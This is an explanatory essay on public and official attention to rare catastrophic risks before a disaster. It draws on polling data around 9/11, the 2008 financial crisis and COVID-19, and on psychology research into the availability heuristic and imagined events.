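# Public and official attention to rare catastrophic risks before a disaster

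## What attention to a risk means and how it is measured

Low-probability catastrophic risks are dangers that are very unlikely in any one year but would do enormous harm, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a major earthquake beneath a large city. Citizens, journalists and governments mostly have to decide how much attention to give them while nothing is happening. If an event has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year, an official who serves for thirty years has about a three-in-four chance of retiring without having seen it (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). A shock is a sudden event that makes a risk impossible to ignore, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before a shock, it is hard even to establish whether people are attending to a risk, because the answer depends so much on how one asks.

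In September 2014, soon after the jihadist group Islamic State in Iraq and Syria (ISIS) beheaded two American journalists, 91% of Americans in a Washington Post/ABC News poll called ISIS a very or somewhat serious threat to the country's vital interests. At about the same time, the polling firm Gallup asked 1,017 adults to name the most important problem facing the United States, and 4% mentioned terrorism. Frank Newport, who compared the two figures in Gallup's *Americans' Views of Terrorism as a Problem Facing the Nation*, called terrorism a "bubbling under" issue because people rate it as important when a pollster asks about it, but few mention it unprompted.

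People in those samples were not necessarily inconsistent, since the two questions measure different things. The 91% measures concern, or how worried people say they are about a risk when a question names it. The 4% measures salience, or how readily a risk comes to mind unprompted and how it ranks against other problems. Neither figure measures judged probability, or how likely people think the event is. The closest measure in Newport's collection is a CNN poll in which seven in ten Americans believed that ISIS had the resources to attack the United States, but a person could believe that and still think an attack unlikely.

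Willingness to pay or act is different again, and it depends heavily on how much is asked of people. The Washington Times (2014) reported that 71% supported airstrikes against ISIS in the Post/ABC poll, but that later that month fewer than four in ten told CNN they supported sending ground troops. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, a review of survey data by the psychologist Susan Fiske, found a similar gap over a much larger danger. The average American adult believed nuclear war would be horrific but felt and did little about it.

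### The public, media and policy agendas

The public agenda is the set of issues that citizens are attending to at a given time. The media agenda is the same for news outlets, and the policy agenda is the same for government bodies. Researchers measure each with different instruments, and none is very good alone.

Surveys are the main way to measure the public agenda. Respondents answer open questions in their own words and closed questions by choosing from answers the pollster supplies. Pollsters also ask how closely people follow a story. In Pew Research Center's *September 11-14, 2014 Omnibus Final Topline* (2014), 37% said they followed the news about ISIS "very closely". Counts of web searches are another measure. Their advantage is that no interviewer prompts the searches, though people can search out of curiosity as easily as out of worry.

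Closed questions are easy to ask and compare, but the answers vary with the response options. In the poll behind the 91% figure, six in ten called the ISIS threat "very" serious, according to ABC News' *Broad Backing for Air Strikes on ISIS* (2014). CNN's late-September poll had an extra option, and 45% said "very serious", 23% "fairly serious" and 23% "somewhat serious". The total is again 91%, but the top category is about fifteen points smaller. Opinion may have changed somewhat over the three weeks between the polls, but the extra option is the more likely explanation. When Gallup offered "critical threat" and "important threat" instead, the shares were 50% and 31%.

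A deeper problem with closed questions is that respondents give up nothing by agreeing. In February 2014, 77% of Americans told Gallup that international terrorism was a critical threat, while about 1% were naming terrorism as the top problem. Very high concern can evidently coexist for years with almost no salience. Anyone arguing that the public is worried about a risk, or that it is not, can usually find a poll to support the claim.

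Researchers measure the media agenda by counting stories on a topic in a fixed set of outlets over a fixed period. The count depends on the outlets and search terms they choose, and a story about a film plot may carry the same weight as one about a government report.

Researchers can measure attention on the policy agenda by tracking hearings, bills, laws and budgets. The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones edited a volume whose chapters draw on shared datasets of this kind, typically covering about fifty years of American government. Some of these measures reflect more commitment from officials than others, since a committee can hold a hearing without committing anyone to spend money. But Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, regard budget changes on their own as a poor indicator of political attention, because spending can rise merely when more people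 become eligible for a benefit. They instead counted changes in government organisations, because founding, replacing or abolishing an agency takes an explicit decision. They concede that this measure can miss changes within an agency, as when the Army Corps of Engineers changed its whole approach to environmental issues without significantly changing its structure.

### What the most-important-problem question can and cannot show

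The question that produced the 4% dates from the 1930s, when George Gallup developed it. Interviewers usually ask respondents what they think is the most important problem facing the country today. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) describes it as the most frequently used survey measure of the public agenda, with more than 450 surveys since 1950. Much of its value comes from the length of the series and from respondents answering without a prompt. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) reports an experiment in which answers to open questions did, on balance, reflect respondents' important concerns, which is evidence against the suspicion that people simply repeat whatever was on the news.

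What the answers do not measure is importance alone. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separates two quantities that the question runs together. One is the importance of an issue to a person, I. The other is the degree to which it is a problem, P, which is the distance between what the person wants and what the person sees. Each respondent *i* then names whichever issue *j* has the largest product:

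MIPᵢ = maxⱼ (Iᵢⱼ × Pᵢⱼ)

Suppose someone gives pandemics an importance of 0.3 and the economy 0.2. P is 1 for pandemics because there isn't one, and 5 for the economy because there is a recession. The products are 0.3 and 1.0, so the person answers "the economy". If new evidence tripled the person's sense that pandemic preparations are inadequate, the product for pandemics would rise to 0.9 and the answer would still be "the economy". If the recession then ended, the answer might switch to pandemics even though the person's view of them hadn't changed again.

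Newport's 2014 material fits this account. In a Gallup survey that January, terrorism ranked well above average in importance, but it was also one of the two issues Americans were least dissatisfied with. Few people mention an issue when its importance (I) is high but the degree to which they see it as a problem (P) is low. The same should hold for almost any catastrophic risk in a quiet period, so a share near zero could mean either that the public has never thought about the danger or that it thinks the authorities have it under control.

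Wlezien's evidence for the competition between issues comes from Gallup data for 1945 to 2000. Over the whole period, mentions of foreign affairs, the economy and everything else correlated negatively with one another, but the trade-off between economic and foreign mentions appears only before 1973. Asking people for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found the two sets of answers strikingly similar and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". The answers are not a proxy for willingness to pay either, since they correspond poorly with the public's preferences on government spending, according to Jennings and Wlezien (2015), in *Preferences, Problems and Representation*.

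Polls also have too few respondents to track rarely named risks well. In a sample of 1,017 people, 4% is about forty respondents and 1% is about ten. Before September 2001, fewer than 0.5% usually named terrorism, or at most five people in a sample of that size. Pollsters report such a small share as a zero or an asterisk, or include it in "other". If mentions of a risk doubled from two people in a thousand to four, the published table would probably look the same, although four in a thousand American adults is about a million people.

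Wording affects answers even more than sample size does, and it shifts answers about distant dangers in a particular direction. The standard question covers only this country and the present. In September 2009, Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned members of a national internet panel to one of four versions of the question, with 211 to 237 people in each group. The table gives the share whose first answer fell in each category.

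| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment | Terrorism | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, today | 49% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| World, today | 32% | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| World, in the future | 21% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| World, in the future, "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% | 10% | 2% |

The environment went from almost no mentions to first place, and a telephone survey of 1,005 adults that November gave much the same result (2% against 21%). In a third experiment, changing only "important" to "serious" left the environment at 1%, so that wording change did not explain the rise.

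The last version of the question is not obviously a truer measure of what Americans care about. It asks people to imagine a future in which no one acts, which favours slow, worldwide threats over problems such as losing a job. It is more a different question than a correction of the old one, and Yeager and colleagues suggest only that surveys might include both. They do have some evidence that people mean their answers. In the telephone survey, 76% wanted the federal government to put "a great deal" or "a lot" of effort into such future problems, and this group named the environment more than twice as often as the rest (24% against 11%). The experiments leave little doubt that a low share of answers to the standard question is weak evidence of indifference to a future catastrophe.

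The last problem is coding, in which researchers sort free answers into categories. Shin (2025), in *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, analysed answers from 10,492 Americans between October 2023 and May 2025 and counted only exactly matching words. Under that rule, "inflation" led every wave but never exceeded 7.5%, and "immigration" and "illegal immigration" were counted separately. Gallup's broader categories produce higher shares from the same kind of answer, but it can still be hard to tell which answers belong together. In September 2014 another 3% of Gallup's respondents named the situation in Iraq, and it is unclear whether they were thinking about ISIS. This problem especially affects new risks without a settled name, because their few mentions can end up in several categories.

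### Downs's issue-attention cycle

All these measures are snapshots. The best-known account of how attention moves over time comes from Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, which the American political scientist Anthony Downs wrote during a surge of public interest in the environment. He argued that attention to most domestic problems follows its own rhythm, largely independent of whether the problem is getting better or worse, and he divided that rhythm into five stages:

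1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups may already be alarmed, but the public is paying little attention.
2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, the public wakes up to the problem, often after dramatic events such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, and expects society to solve it fairly soon.
3. People then realise what progress would cost, both in money and in sacrifices by large groups who benefit from present arrangements.
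4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, some push away a thought that threatens them, and others get bored, while a newer issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but agencies and programmes from the years of high interest almost always survive.

The pre-problem stage is the one that matters most for rare catastrophes, and it is also the one about which Downs has least to tell. He observes that conditions are usually far worse in this stage than when the public finally takes an interest, and gives racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. Those problems were already hurting millions of people. Downs in fact expected the cycle mainly for problems from which a minority, usually under 15% of the population, is suffering at the time. A pandemic that has not happened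 has no victims, so experts can point only to a forecast. As for what moves an issue out of the first stage, Downs mentions dramatic events "or other reasons" and leaves it there. (Political scientists later gave the name focusing event to a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time.)

His examples had also all left the pre-problem stage by the time he wrote, so we cannot use a theory built on them to estimate what share of expert alarms never reach the public, or how many of those deserved attention.

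Peters and Hogwood point out that Downs relied on his own perception of events, not on data. Their test covered 2,071 organisational changes in the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. For the environment, they recorded no changes before the 1960s, eleven in that decade and twenty-two from 1970 to mid-1982. Organisational activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In the areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards, which supports Downs's claim that attention to an issue does not fall all the way back to its earlier level. The comparison is rough, because for areas that peaked in the 1940s the earlier period covers only 1933 to 1939.

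The word "boredom" also overstates the decline in public concern for the environment. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed a decade of polling and reported that pollution had largely disappeared from answers to open-ended questions about the biggest problems, while support for environmental protection had lasted. The split remained a generation later. Resources reported that 12% of Americans in January 1996 listed air and water pollution among the things that most concerned them, compared with 47% for crime and lawlessness, even though concern for the environment had by then become close to universal.

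## What polls recorded before and after three shocks

Gallup has asked the most-important-problem question every month since 2001, so it has results from shortly before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008, and the arrival of COVID-19 in the United States. These polls show how many people named the danger beforehand, how quickly that number rose and how long it stayed high. Because all three disasters happened, the polls cannot show how often ignored risks did not lead to disaster.

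### Terrorism

Gallup finished a poll on 10 September 2001, the day before the attacks. Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) puts the share who named terrorism in that poll at less than half of 1%. The true figure may have been zero, because the full table of answers in Gillespie's *Terrorism Reaches Status of Korean and Vietnam Wars as Most Important Problem* has a dash for terrorism in September and in the four earlier polls going back to May. The dash presumably means that nobody mentioned it, since overpopulation, child abuse and AIDS each have an asterisk for September, Gallup's mark for a share below 0.5%. In the same poll, 39% of respondents named some economic problem and 11% named education.

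In the next poll, on 11–14 October, 46% named terrorism. Another 10% mentioned war or a feeling of fear in the country, and 8% mentioned national security. Other answers fell even though respondents could name more than one problem. Economic mentions dropped to 20%, education to 3%, and crime from 7% to 1%. People also gave fewer answers each, since the shares added up to 125% in September and 108% in October. Terrorism probably pushed schools and crime out of mind, as Wlezien's account of competition between issues would predict, since neither is likely to have improved that much in five weeks. Gillespie compares the result with the Korean War in 1951 and the Vietnam War in 1967, which between 50% and 60% of Americans named at their height.

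Mentions of terrorism began to fall almost at once, to 37% in November 2001 and 19% in September 2002, by which time the economy was back at the top of the list. They fell to 11% in September 2006 and 1% in August 2010. Gallup suggests this was because there had been no further major attack on American soil and economic worries were crowding out most other issues.

The way answers were coded may also account for some of the decline. The war in Iraq was the most common answer from 2003 to early 2008, peaking at 38% in February 2007. A person who said "terrorism" in 2001 could have said "Iraq" in 2007 with much the same fear in mind.

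New threats raised mentions of terrorism for a few months at a time. Mentions rose to 8% in January 2010, after a man's failed attempt to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit on Christmas Day. Gallup observed in 2014 that each spike since 2001 had been smaller than the one before, but in December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and in San Bernardino, California, it recorded 16%. The size of a spike probably depends more on what happened than on how many spikes came before it. Mentions fell to 9% in January 2016 and 7% in February.

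### COVID-19

Almost no one named disease at the start of 2020 either. Jones and Saad (2020), in *Gallup Poll Social Series*, tabulate the answers from seven monthly polls between August 2019 and February 2020, and the table has no row for disease. A more detailed breakdown of the February poll includes "Cancer/Diseases", but at most five of the 1,028 respondents gave that answer, which rounds to 0%. The most common answer that month was the government or poor leadership, at 32%.

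Gallup's February poll ran from the 3rd to the 16th, when the outbreak in China was already in the news, so some respondents may have meant the virus but used other words for it. Mentions of health care rose from 6% in January to 10% in February. Saint Leo University (2020) found a similar rise in its poll of 17–22 February, and a scientist who commented on the results wondered whether the coronavirus was behind it. If the virus explained all of Gallup's increase, about 4% of Americans were referring to it by mid-February. That figure is probably too high, because health care answers are usually about costs, insurance coverage and the health system.

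Gallup found that 13% named the virus as the country's biggest problem in its poll of 2–13 March, and 45% did in its poll of 1–14 April. The March figure is low considering how much people already knew. Gallup's *10 Key Findings* cites a Wall Street Journal/NBC News survey of 11–13 March in which 99% of registered voters had seen, read or heard about the coronavirus. In a Pew survey at about the same time, 51% of Americans were following news about it very closely. Many of them evidently still thought something else was a bigger problem.

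After April, mentions of COVID-19 fell to 20% by the poll of 28 May to 4 June, then rose to 30% in July, as Gallup reported, and to 35% in August, as UPI (2020) reported. The June drop came as mentions of race relations jumped from 1% to 19% after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis. The July rise came with growing worry about infection rates and was almost entirely among Democrats, whose mentions went up 14 points to 38%.

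The share naming the virus next fell sharply in January 2021, by 11 points to 22%. Gallup's *Americans' Concern Grows About Government, National Discord* (2021) suggests that the first vaccines had given people hope of bringing the pandemic under control. In April 2021, a year after the peak, the share was 20%. It was 27% among Democrats and those leaning Democratic, and 13% on the Republican side, according to Gallup (2021).

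Mentions of COVID-19 fell to 8% in June 2021, when new cases and deaths were at their lowest, and returned to 20% in January 2022. They then fell to 13% in February and 3% in March. Gallup's *Inflation Dominates Americans' Economic Concerns in March* (2022) puts mentions of inflation at 17% that month and mentions of the situation with Russia and Ukraine at 9%, up from less than 0.5% in January.

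The share of people who named the virus the country's most important problem followed the course of the disease to some extent, but it also fell when another issue drew attention or a solution seemed close. People could still regard the virus as serious when that share was low. Late in 2020, 28% gave that answer, while far more named the virus the most urgent health problem. Gallup had not recorded a higher share for any problem on the health question in at least 33 years.

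### The financial crisis

Many Americans were already naming the economy as a problem well before Lehman Brothers failed. Jacobe's *Economy Widely Viewed as Most Important Problem* reports that 22% named some aspect of the economy as the most important problem in October 2007, 49% in February 2008 and 55% in March 2008, six months before the bank collapsed. In a Pew survey that summer, 61% mentioned the economy, according to The Washington Times (2008).

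Other pollsters recorded different levels but the same upward trend. In polls by Ipsos (2009), the share naming an economic problem rose from 6% in April 2007 to 20% in January 2008 and 44% that July. CBS News reported only 8% for January 2007. In a CBS and New York Times survey conducted from 12 to 16 September 2008, ending the day after Lehman's collapse, 48% of registered voters chose the economy and jobs as the issue that mattered most to their vote. CBS News' *Economy, Jobs Dominate Voters' Minds* reports that this was eight points more than a month earlier, so the share was already 40% before the bankruptcy.

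People were answering from experience, and Jacobe points to rising food and energy prices, falling house prices and slower job growth. Fuel is the clearest example. In June 2008 a quarter of Americans named fuel prices as the most important problem. By December petrol cost less than two dollars a gallon in most of the country, and Gallup's *Economy Entrenched as Nation’s Most Important Problem* found that only 1% still named fuel prices. The public's view of the economy was also fairly accurate. In the Pew survey, 54% said the country was already in a recession and another 18% said it was in a depression. By December, reports dated the start of the recession to about a year earlier.

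Many Americans were already unhappy with the economy before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In Gallup polls, the share who called economic conditions poor rose from 15% in January 2007 to 25% in January 2008 and 47% on 8–11 September, days before the bankruptcy. The failure then pushed it much higher, to 73% by 10–12 October. The share who named the economy in general as the country's most important problem grew more slowly, from 41% in September to 47% in October and 58% in November. Including specific economic problems such as unemployment, the total was 77% in November and 86% in February 2009.

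These polls don't show that the public foresaw a banking collapse, since a respondent who complained about petrol in June 2008 was describing a household budget. Jacobe thought in March that the turmoil in financial markets had most likely not yet fully reached the polls. The crisis had an early stage that directly hurt tens of millions of people, and they named that stage when polled. The September 2001 attacks had no such stage for ordinary Americans, and in February 2020 the pandemic had barely begun to affect them.

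People do not always name the economy in polls when it is doing badly, however. In the spring of 2020 the American economy shrank at an annualised rate of nearly 33%, but only 9% of Americans named an economic problem that July. Gallup suggests, as "only a theory", that people saw the downturn as an effect of COVID-19 that would end once the medical crisis was over. If so, they were naming the disease rather than its economic effects.

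### Speed of rise and rate of decay

The table compares all mentions of each problem. Its starting figure for the economy comes from March 2008 because the September figure above counts only people who answered "the economy" in general terms.

| | Terrorism | COVID-19 | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | under 0.5% (September 2001) | about 0% (February 2020) | 55% (March 2008) |
| Peak | 46% (October 2001) | 45% (April 2020) | 86% (February 2009) |
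| Time between these readings | 1 month | 2 months | 11 months |
| Average rise per month | about 46 points | about 22 points | about 3 points |
| Later reading | 19% (September 2002) | 20% (April 2021) | 69% (May 2009) |

Concern about terrorism may have risen faster than the table shows, because Gallup did not ask the question between the attacks and 11 October. The peaks for terrorism and COVID-19 are almost identical, which is probably a coincidence. The two events had little in common except that both dominated the news and made people fear for their own safety.

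A half-life is the time a quantity takes to fall by half, and it offers a simple way to compare the declines. If S₀ is the share at the peak and Sₜ is the share *t* months later, and if the decline is exponential (the same proportion disappears each month), then the half-life is

h = t × ln 2 / ln(S₀ / Sₜ)

For terrorism, from October 2001 to September 2002:

h = 11 × 0.693 / ln(46 / 19) ≈ 8.6 months

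For COVID-19, from April 2020 to April 2021:

h = 12 × 0.693 / ln(45 / 20) ≈ 10.3 months

The difference is too small to mean much, since an error of two points in each of the later polls would close it. In both cases salience fell by more than half in about a year, even though the dangers took different courses. No second attack on the scale of 2001 followed, whereas the virus was still spreading a year after its salience peaked. The decline therefore cannot simply be a response to the danger going away. Two cases are hardly enough to establish a general rate.

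The exponential assumption also fails because the half-life changes with the period measured. Mentions of terrorism had a half-life of about five years between September 2002 and September 2006, and a little over one year over the following four years. For COVID-19, the half-life from April 2020 to March 2022 was about six months. Someone calculating it in early June 2020 would have found a half-life of about seven weeks and expected mentions to be near 10% by late July, but they were at 30%.

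Polls on the economy also show that extrapolating can mislead, because public concern can last for years when people continue to feel the harm. The share of Americans naming an economic issue as the country's most important problem fell from 86% in February 2009 to 69% in May, as consumers' mood improved, according to Gallup's *Smaller Majority Calls Economy “Most Important Problem”*. The formula gives a half-life of a little over nine months, similar to the other two. At that rate, the share would have fallen to about 9% by September 2011. But 39% named jobs or unemployment alone that month, because unemployment was still high.

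### Concern before the shocks

The figures so far measure only salience. The best evidence on concern is Gallup's published results from February 2020, because Gallup asked about the coronavirus by name in the same survey in which almost nobody mentioned it unprompted.

| | Very or somewhat worried that they or their family will be exposed | Very or somewhat confident in the federal government's ability to handle an outbreak | Named the virus as the most important problem |
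|---|---|---|---|
| 3–16 February 2020 | 36% | 77% | about 0% |
| 2–13 March 2020 | 60% | 61% | 13% |

More than a third of Americans were already worried about the virus in February, even though it was not yet salient. This may be because most people thought the government could cope, so the outbreak was not yet much of a problem in Wlezien's sense. Confidence in the government then fell by 16 points in a month, as mentions of the virus began to rise. The survey cannot show that one caused the other, since cases and news coverage were growing at the same time.

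Worry soon levelled off. In Gallup's second March reading, 63% of Americans were very worried (24%) or somewhat worried (39%) about exposure. Gallup noted that this had changed little since the first March reading, despite the exponential growth in cases. Yet the share who named the virus as the top problem more than tripled between early March and early April. Something other than fear of infection must have driven that rise, and disruption to daily life is a good candidate. In a survey of 13–16 March, 36% said the virus had disrupted their lives to a fair extent and 19% said the disruption was major. By April most of the country was under orders to stay at home, and the pandemic had directly affected many people's daily lives, as petrol prices had in 2008.

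The February question named a virus that was already killing people in China, so it measured concern only a few weeks before the shock reached the United States. Americans might have answered a general question about pandemics quite differently in an ordinary year, such as 2018.

The gap in the 2014 polls between concern about terrorism and unprompted mentions of it also appears in earlier and later polls. In 2010, 1% named terrorism unprompted, but 75% told Gallup it would be extremely or very important to their vote in that year's midterm elections. In March 2022, 38% said they worried "a great deal" about the possibility of a terrorist attack in the United States, and another 27% said "a fair amount". Yet the table of unprompted answers in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2022) has a dash for terrorism that month, the same mark as in September 2001.

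Terrorism did not rank near the top when pollsters named it as an issue, either. In 2010 Americans rated the economy, jobs, federal spending, corruption in government and health care as more important. In 2022 terrorism tied with drug use for second-lowest among fourteen issues, ahead of only unemployment. A danger that has caused little harm for a long time tends to rank below problems that people are living with, even when pollsters name both.

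These later answers do not show how worried Americans would have said they were in August 2001, because the attacks may have created much of the concern. Officials had received warnings before both the 2001 and 2020 shocks, but unprompted answers gave them no sign either time that the public was pressing for action. A low reading also would not have helped anyone judge the danger, since terrorism had the same dash in the summer of 2001 as in the spring of 2022, and only the first came shortly before an attack that killed thousands.

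## How memory and imagination shape judged risk

Polls can show that people aren't thinking about a danger, but they can't explain why. The best-known explanation comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. In *Availability* (1973), they argued that people often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. If they are right, people are likely to underestimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, because nobody can remember one.

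### Judging by what comes to mind

Suppose someone wants to know how common divorce is in their town but has no records to consult. They try to think of people they know who have divorced, and the more quickly names come to mind, the more common divorce seems. They are judging frequency by how easily they can remember examples, which is an easier question to answer.

People may not even need to finish searching their memory for examples, because they can evidently tell almost at once how well the search would go. In one study, Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 students seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. For other categories, the students made the lists. Across sixteen categories, the average estimate correlated with the average number listed at 0.93.

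The shortcut often works, because common things are usually easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to find. In a study from the same paper, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are much easier to recall by their first letter. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for a majority of the letters. In other versions of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

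Fame has a similar effect. Participants heard a recording of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names.

### What people think kills them

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) extended the idea from word lists to 41 causes of death in the United States. In the first experiment, people saw pairs of causes and chose the one they thought killed more Americans. Students were right 71% of the time and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, 77%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

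A later experiment asked people to estimate yearly deaths from various causes. To give everyone a starting number, the researchers told one group that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution killed 1,000. The table compares some of the participants' average estimates with the official statistics. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

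| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimate by 39 people given the motor accident figure | Estimate by 31 people given the electrocution figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
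| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated deaths from rare causes and greatly underestimated deaths from common ones. In the first group, overestimates gave way to underestimates at about 800 deaths a year. Estimates also differed between causes of similar frequency. Floods seemed deadlier than asthma, which killed nine times as many people, and homicide seemed almost as deadly as stroke.

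Participants estimated the death toll from botulism at dozens or hundreds of times its true level. Such overestimates for rare causes count against the idea that people neglect catastrophes because they treat all small risks as zero. But the researchers had named botulism, so the study doesn't show how many participants would have thought of it unprompted. The estimates also depended on the starting figure participants were given, and changing it cut the estimate for botulism from 379 to 88.

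Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage contributed to people's misjudgments of how often different causes kill. They counted the deaths reported in their local daily paper in Oregon over 184 days. Nineteen of the 41 causes they studied never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer. The paper reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and 49 from heart disease, although heart disease killed about 8,000 times as many Americans. It reported more than nine times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. How often a cause appeared in the paper also helped predict whether people overestimated its frequency.

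Warning people did not help. In one follow-up, the researchers explained to 29 students how publicity and imagination distort such judgements, then asked them to improve on earlier answers that had been badly wrong. On average, 53.8% of their new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52.4% among 27 students who got no explanation.

For decades, textbooks used this study to argue that sensational news makes people overestimate sensational risks. Only half of that argument has held up. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) compared the original data with later studies in Germany and Switzerland that used the same causes of death. Pachur sorted the causes into dramatic ones, such as tornadoes and homicide, and quiet ones, such as stroke, then checked whether each ranked higher in the media, and in people's estimates, than in the mortality statistics.

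The media over-represented dramatic causes in all three countries, but people overestimated them only in the American data from the 1970s. With the three studies combined, the data were about seven times more likely if people misjudge dramatic and quiet causes in the same way than if they don't (a Bayes factor of 0.137). Most of the other datasets Pachur found, which had estimates but no measure of media coverage, also showed no sign that people overestimated dramatic causes.

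The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates in every country, with a Bayes factor of about 120. So people seem to consult memory, as the availability heuristic requires, but they give more weight to people they knew than to people they read about. That is sensible for diabetes but close to useless for a rare catastrophe, because a person's acquaintances will usually include no victims, whether the yearly risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

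These findings concern estimates of how many people die. Pachur leaves open the possibility that the media influence how worried people are and which issues they consider important, so a news story could draw attention to a risk without changing anyone's estimate of the odds.

### Ease of recall and the amount recalled

The word "ease" in the definition could mean how readily examples come to mind or how many of them do. In the study of famous names, a separate group wrote down the names they could remember from the list, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. The famous names came to mind more easily and in greater number, and either difference could have produced the error.

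The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) designed an experiment to separate the effect of how easily people recall examples from the effect of how many they recall. They asked some participants to describe six occasions on which they had behaved assertively and others to describe twelve. Describing twelve is harder, but it gives a person twice as much evidence of being assertive. The participants asked for twelve still rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, which suggests that they took the difficulty of the task as information about themselves.

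Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a further experiment in which participants had a reason to blame distracting music for their difficulty recalling examples. They then relied on how much they had recalled, and rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve examples than after recalling six.

The ease-of-retrieval effect may not be real. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, which shrank by up to a third when they allowed for journals' preference for positive results. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. A post on the blog Replication Index, *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), is much more critical. It cites two failed attempts to repeat the assertiveness study, one with 1,323 participants from a national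 sample and the other registered in advance.

The post also reanalyses 128 published tests. Although 83% of them reported a significant effect, the distribution of the results suggests that only about 8% would have done so if researchers had published every test they ran. The post estimates that the average effect is practically zero. It has not been peer reviewed, and its statistical correction could be too strong, but the failure in the large sample is hard to explain away. The effect is at best smaller and less reliable than its fame suggests.

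People may judge a risk by how easily they can recall examples or by how many they recall. Both accounts predict that a disaster that has never happened, such as an engineered pandemic, will seem unlikely, because there are no examples to recall. The difference would matter to someone planning a public warning. If ease matters, asking people to list a dozen ways a pandemic could start might make one seem less likely, because most people would run out of ideas. A longer list should be more alarming if people judge by the number of examples.

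Replication Index finds stronger evidence that ease of recall matters in a few studies of judgements about things people know little about, such as how expensive a shop is. People have strong opinions about their own assertiveness but very few about the probability of an unfamiliar catastrophe, so ease of recall could matter more when they judge that probability, though this is a guess from studies of shopping.

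### Events nobody has seen

To judge the risk of an event without precedent, people have to use imagination instead of memory. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that they try to construct a story that leads from the present situation to the event. If no reasonable story comes to mind, they treat the event as impossible or very unlikely. If many stories come to mind, or one that is especially compelling, the event seems probable. Tversky and Kahneman gave examples for this proposal but no experiments.

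The proposal implies that people can misjudge risk in several ways. They tend to build simple stories in which only the most obvious things change, while real disasters often need several changes together. A compelling story can also stop them from thinking of others. A doctor in the paper's main example decides that a patient is unlikely to attempt suicide because he does not resemble any suicidal patient the doctor has met. By the same reasoning, someone who vividly remembers one terrorist attack or epidemic may dismiss a danger that looks different.

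Past events can also limit the size of the disasters that people imagine. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in 1962. The largest flood they had recently experienced seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. They could imagine another flood, but not a much worse one. (The effect of personal experience on concern is a large subject of its own, which the next section takes up.)

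People are also poor at imagining rapid growth. When Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, the median answer was 2,250. When the same numbers were in ascending order, it was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. Mental arithmetic differs from judging an epidemic, but a person who extrapolates in the same way from a few dozen cases will also underestimate the total.

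Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates, those who imagined a Carter victory then rated Carter's chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

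An election result is easy to picture, however. Most people have seen a candidate smile and wave on television, and the two outcomes look much alike apart from the winner's face. Carroll's experiment therefore does not show what happens when people struggle to imagine an event.

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students at Arizona State University about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. They gave it two sets of symptoms, one familiar (low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches) and one hard to picture (a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver). Some students only read the description, while others also had to imagine having the disease and describe what it would be like.

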